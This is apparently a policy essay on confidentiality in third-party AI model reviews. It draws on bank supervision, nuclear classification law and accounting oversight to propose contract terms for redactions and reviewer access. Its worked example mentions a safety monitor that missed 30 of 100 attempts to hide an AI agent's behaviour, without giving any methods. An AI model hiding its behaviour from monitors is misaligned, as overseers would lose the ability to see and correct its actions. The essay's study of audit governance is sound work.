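The regulator also owns the overall rating it gives the bank, from one (best) to five, and the letters it sends about problems the bank must fix. Regulators call all this "confidential supervisory information". The bank can show it to its directors and to staff who need it, and sometimes to its lawyers and auditors. The bank cannot show it to investors or advertise an excellent rating. A person who takes or misuses the information can face prosecution for stealing government property, which carries a maximum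 sentence of ten years in prison.

Actual punishments can be much lighter. In 2014 Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner who had moved to Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential documents from a friend at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Both men pleaded guilty to a minor charge and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and about $36 million to the Federal Reserve, even though it had reported the leak itself. Fines that large give an employer a strong reason to watch its staff. A small nonprofit like METR could not pay them, so they would do more to deter a developer that received another company's secrets.

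Secrecy makes it easier for a bank to be candid, because an executive can tell an examiner that a risk model is faulty without the admission appearing in the press. Publishing a bad rating could also start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered.

The harm from this secrecy became clear when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve reported the following month that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors with millions of dollars there had no way to know this. The Federal Reserve also concluded that supervisors had not done enough about the problems they found. The secrecy had kept outsiders from criticising the supervisors earlier.

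The argument about bank runs does not transfer well to AI, because customers who abandon a dangerous model do not make it more dangerous, and their departure gives the developer a reason to fix it. Publicity could still do harm if it showed attackers how to exploit a flaw before the developer had repaired it. That risk is a reason to keep the method of attack secret for a few months, but it does not justify keeping a rating secret for decades.

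If Congress copied bank supervision unchanged, the government would learn more about frontier developers and the public would probably learn less. A federal examiner would have seen everything METR saw at Anthropic. But Anthropic could not have published the finding that it was improving its models about twice as fast, and the examiner could not have told the public that most of the best evidence was missing. A better version would keep the right of access but require the regulator to publish its main conclusions. Bank regulators already must publish their final enforcement orders.

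### Clearing reviewers and classifying findings

A government could also treat the most dangerous findings about AI models as state secrets. American classification rules could already cover a dangerous capability that a government laboratory found in its own tests, but probably not one that METR found under a private contract, because the government would not own or control that finding.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "restricted data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to make energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, and stays secret until the government declassifies it. Read literally, the definition would include a correct weapon design produced by an AI model. Anyone who passes on restricted data with reason to believe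 that it will be used to harm the United States or help another country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result.

In 2001 the government used this law to classify a laser method of enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had developed privately. A similar law for AI could let the government classify a developer's method of training dangerous capabilities as restricted data. The developer would keep its patents and profits but could no longer decide whom to tell about the method.

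It is unclear how far American courts would enforce such a law against the press. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "secret from birth" rule was compatible with free speech. An AI capability would be even harder to contain, because anyone with a comparable model could rediscover it.

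Giving reviewers security clearances would still have some benefits. Reviewers need to have seen real weapon designs to tell whether a model's answer would work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has that knowledge and has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. It also gave the company unclassified indicators of dangerous conversations, which Anthropic used to build a filter. Without those indicators, classification could have defeated the purpose of the tests, because the engineers who needed to fix the model had no clearance to read what was wrong with it.

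The public learned little from those tests. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models said that the company did not publish the results, though it described its own biological tests in detail. Secrecy may be the right choice for nuclear weapons, but officials would be tempted to extend it to cyberattacks, automated research and evasion of human control, which all bear on national security. Officials who can classify a finding have few reasons not to. In the redacted assessment of Anthropic, METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing and what kind it was, but a classified annex might not permit even that.

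Clearances would also give the government influence over who reviewed AI models. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Secretary voided that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Courts rarely question the reasons for denying a clearance, so a reviewer who had criticised a developer the government favoured could have little recourse. Most reviewers who are not American citizens would be ineligible.

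A narrower law would avoid some of these problems. It could classify only the details that would help someone build a weapon, and require officials to publish an unclassified statement of which model they tested, whether it crossed a danger threshold and what the developer did about it. In the earlier example, officials would then publish the conclusion about biological weapons but keep the instructions secret.

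### Terms for a better contract

Developers and reviewers could adopt better terms without waiting for a legislature. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want developers to be able to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over an auditor's conclusions. The table separates their proposals from inferences from the laws above.

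| Term | What it would do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Stop developers from offering weaker terms to friendlier reviewers | Brundage and colleagues |
| Full report for a regulator | Let an authority read what the public cannot | Brundage and colleagues, "in some cases" |
| Deep, secure access | Give reviewers records, staff interviews and model internals under tight security | Brundage and colleagues |
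| Closed list of redaction grounds | Forbid cuts for embarrassment or general commercial sensitivity | Inference from SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act |
| Neutral arbiter | Take the final decision on a disputed cut away from the developer | Inference from the FRONTIER Act and the US classification appeals panel |
| Expiry dates | End secrecy after a fixed time or event | Inference from US classification rules |
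| Mandatory redaction statement | Tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered | Inference from METR's practice and the ISC's legal duty |
| Guaranteed term of access | Stop a developer from ending a review because of its findings | Inference from the protections for overseers |

These terms would work together in the case of the reviewer who found that a monitor missed 30 of 100 attempts to hide an AI agent's behaviour. The developer cites cybersecurity and wants to remove both the number and the tricks that worked. The reviewer agrees to remove the tricks but not the number. Under the contract, an arbiter with a technical adviser reads the full text and has 14 days to decide. She lets the developer withhold the tricks until it has repaired the monitor, or for six months at most, and restores the number because it would not help an attacker much. If she had missed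 the deadline, the reviewer could have published the number without a ruling.

Someone other than the developer would have to choose the arbiter, or the arbiter would face the same pressures as a reviewer who hopes for more work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could make this choice, although they do not suggest that role for it. It would have standards that the government approves and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron.

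That board also has a good rule about when secrecy expires. If it criticises an accounting firm's quality controls after an inspection, the criticism stays secret for 12 months. The board then publishes it unless the firm has fixed the problem to the board's satisfaction within that time. A similar clause in an AI contract would reward a developer for repairing its monitor rather than just hiding the flaw. The clause would suit evidence about the pace of research less well, because there is nothing to repair. A fixed limit of perhaps a year would be simpler for that evidence, since rivals would gain less from old figures. Brundage and colleagues also discuss expiry, but they mean that an auditor's conclusion should lapse when the system changes.

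Some of their ideas would reduce the need for redactions. A developer could show its most sensitive records to only a few members of the reviewer's team, on its own premises. It could also have an AI system analyse data that the developer would not share directly and give the reviewer the answer. However, a reviewer checking whether a developer's models are trustworthy should not have to rely on one of those models to summarise the evidence.

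Guaranteed access is the hardest term to enforce. A contract could run for two years and let the developer end it early only for a serious breach, such as a leak. But courts are reluctant to force a company to keep working with someone it distrusts, and a nonprofit that charges nothing would struggle to prove that losing access had cost it money. The contract could set reasonable damages in advance, though an American court would refuse to enforce an amount that looked like a punishment. Requiring a public announcement that the review had ended, and why, might be more effective.

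SB 53 could let the state enforce such promises. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it can be fined for not following that framework. If a developer wrote the closed list, the arbiter and the two-year term into its framework, breaking them could violate the Act as well as the contract, and California's Attorney General could sue. The developer could rewrite its framework to drop these commitments, but it would have to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. This use of SB 53 is also an inference, and no court has considered it.

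Large customers could demand the same terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for defence and health. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a model unless an accredited reviewer had examined it under the standard contract and sent the ministry the full report. A developer could still refuse, but would lose the sale.
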